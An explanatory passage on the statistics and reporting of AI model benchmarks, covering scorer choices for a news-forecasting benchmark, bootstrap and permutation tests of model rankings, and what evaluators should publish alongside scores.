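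Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (*WORLDREASONER*, June 2026) checked the scoring of a benchmark for AI agents that forecast news events. In some settings, the agent also draws up a graph of the events it expects to lead to the outcome. The scorer compares these events with a reference graph made after the outcome is known. Two events match if their descriptions are similar and their dates are at most seven days apart. The main scorer measures similarity by shared words, so Chi and colleagues repeated the marking with a model that compares meanings.

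| Setting | All events (F1), shared words | All events (F1), meaning | Key events found, shared words | Key events found, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 13.1% | 13.9% | 4.9% | 6.9% |
| Search up to the forecast date | 17.8% | 20.4% | 9.8% | 14.2% |
| Search up to the day before the outcome | 20.7% | 24.5% | 14.4% | 19.6% |
| Live web search | 17.4% | 20.9% | 10.6% | 14.6% |

Comparing meanings raised the scores by about one to five points. Chi and colleagues report that it left the order of the settings unchanged. That is true for key events, but on the score for all events, live search went from 0.4 points behind search cut off at the forecast date to 0.5 points ahead of it. This doesn't affect their conclusions, because they don't consider live search directly comparable with the other settings.

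The check covers the order of the settings, not the order of the six models. It also doesn't test forecast accuracy, which the benchmark scores differently. Chi and colleagues call the shared-word scores a lower bound, but that holds only if the extra matches are right. Some may be wrong, because two different events in the same week can have similar descriptions.

A ranking can also depend on which questions happen to be in the test. In a study published in September 2026, Sarkar asked eight models several times to list the rules and conditions in each prompt, and ranked them by how much each model's lists for the same prompt overlapped. To test the ranking, Sarkar used a bootstrap, which meant drawing a new set of prompts at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and ranking the models again on that set. Sarkar did this 10,000 times and counted how often each model kept its place.

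| Place in the ranking | How often the model kept it |
|---|---|
| First and second | 68% each |
| Third to sixth | 27% to 48% |
| Seventh | 86% |
| Eighth | 99% |

The ranking reliably identifies the least consistent model but not the most consistent one, because the first-place model had results for only three prompts, while the second-place model had results for 22. The ranking also doesn't measure accuracy, since a model can repeat the same wrong list every time. Mistral's larger model ranked above its smaller one for consistency but found fewer of the rules that were actually in the prompts.

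MathArena reports this uncertainty as a range of ranks. It runs each model four times on every problem and uses a paired permutation test to identify which other models are significantly better or worse. If no model is significantly better than GPT-5, then GPT-5's best possible rank is first, and the number of significantly worse models determines its worst possible rank.

| Model | Average accuracy | Range of ranks |
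|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.3% ± 2.4 | 1–4 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 90.6% ± 2.5 | 1–5 |
| Grok 4 | 90.4% ± 2.5 | 1–5 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 89.3% ± 2.6 | 1–7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 88.3% ± 2.6 | 2–8 |
| GLM 4.5 | 83.7% ± 3.0 | 8–11 |

GPT-5 ranks first, but the results don't rule out that GPT OSS 120B, an open model, is just as good. They do show that both are better than GLM 4.5. The margins of error are calculated as if a model's 520 answers were independent, but each model answered every problem four times, so the margins are probably too narrow for predicting performance on new problems. Producing them takes four times as much computing as a single run.

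Comparing many models will make some differences look significant by chance. Eight models make 28 pairs, and even if all eight were equally good, testing each pair at a 5% threshold would produce one or two significant differences on average.

### What to publish with a score

Readers can apply few of these checks unless evaluators publish the scoring code, its version and its settings. The name of a scorer is not enough, as the two very different "strict" rules for GSM8K showed. MathArena publishes its code and every raw response, and readers can look up how the parser read each answer.

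Reports should also disclose small decisions in the analysis. Sarkar measured some combinations of model and prompt more than once and kept the result from the run with the larger time budget. Keeping the earliest result would have been just as reasonable, but it would have changed the figures for four of the eight models and the rank of three. It would also have lowered the study's headline figure, the share of combinations with identical lists every time, from 27.6% to 20.5%. When Sarkar first compared the two rules, he replaced only one row instead of applying the second rule throughout, which understated the difference. Sarkar now recommends publishing the rule, the results under the alternatives and the date of every measurement.

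Prompt wording is another such decision. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) moved a text-embedding model (one that turns text into numbers for search) from fifth to third of six by giving it its best prompt and leaving the other models on their default prompts.

The software that runs the model can matter as much as the scorer. Verma cites a 2026 survey in which one reasoning model's accuracy on GSM8K varied by 16.6 points across five such programs, with the same weights and prompts. Among the papers in that survey that released no code, only about 36% named the program they used. Verma also asks papers to report the token cap, the typical and longest output lengths, the share of outputs that reached the cap, and the stopping conditions.

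Fiedler's checklist for scores from a model judge covers whether the score is raw or corrected, which answers people marked to measure the judge's error rates, and whether the same rates were used for several models. Reports should give the error rates for each model with their intervals, and state which sources of random variation the intervals account for. If the judge is poor or treats the models differently, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result.
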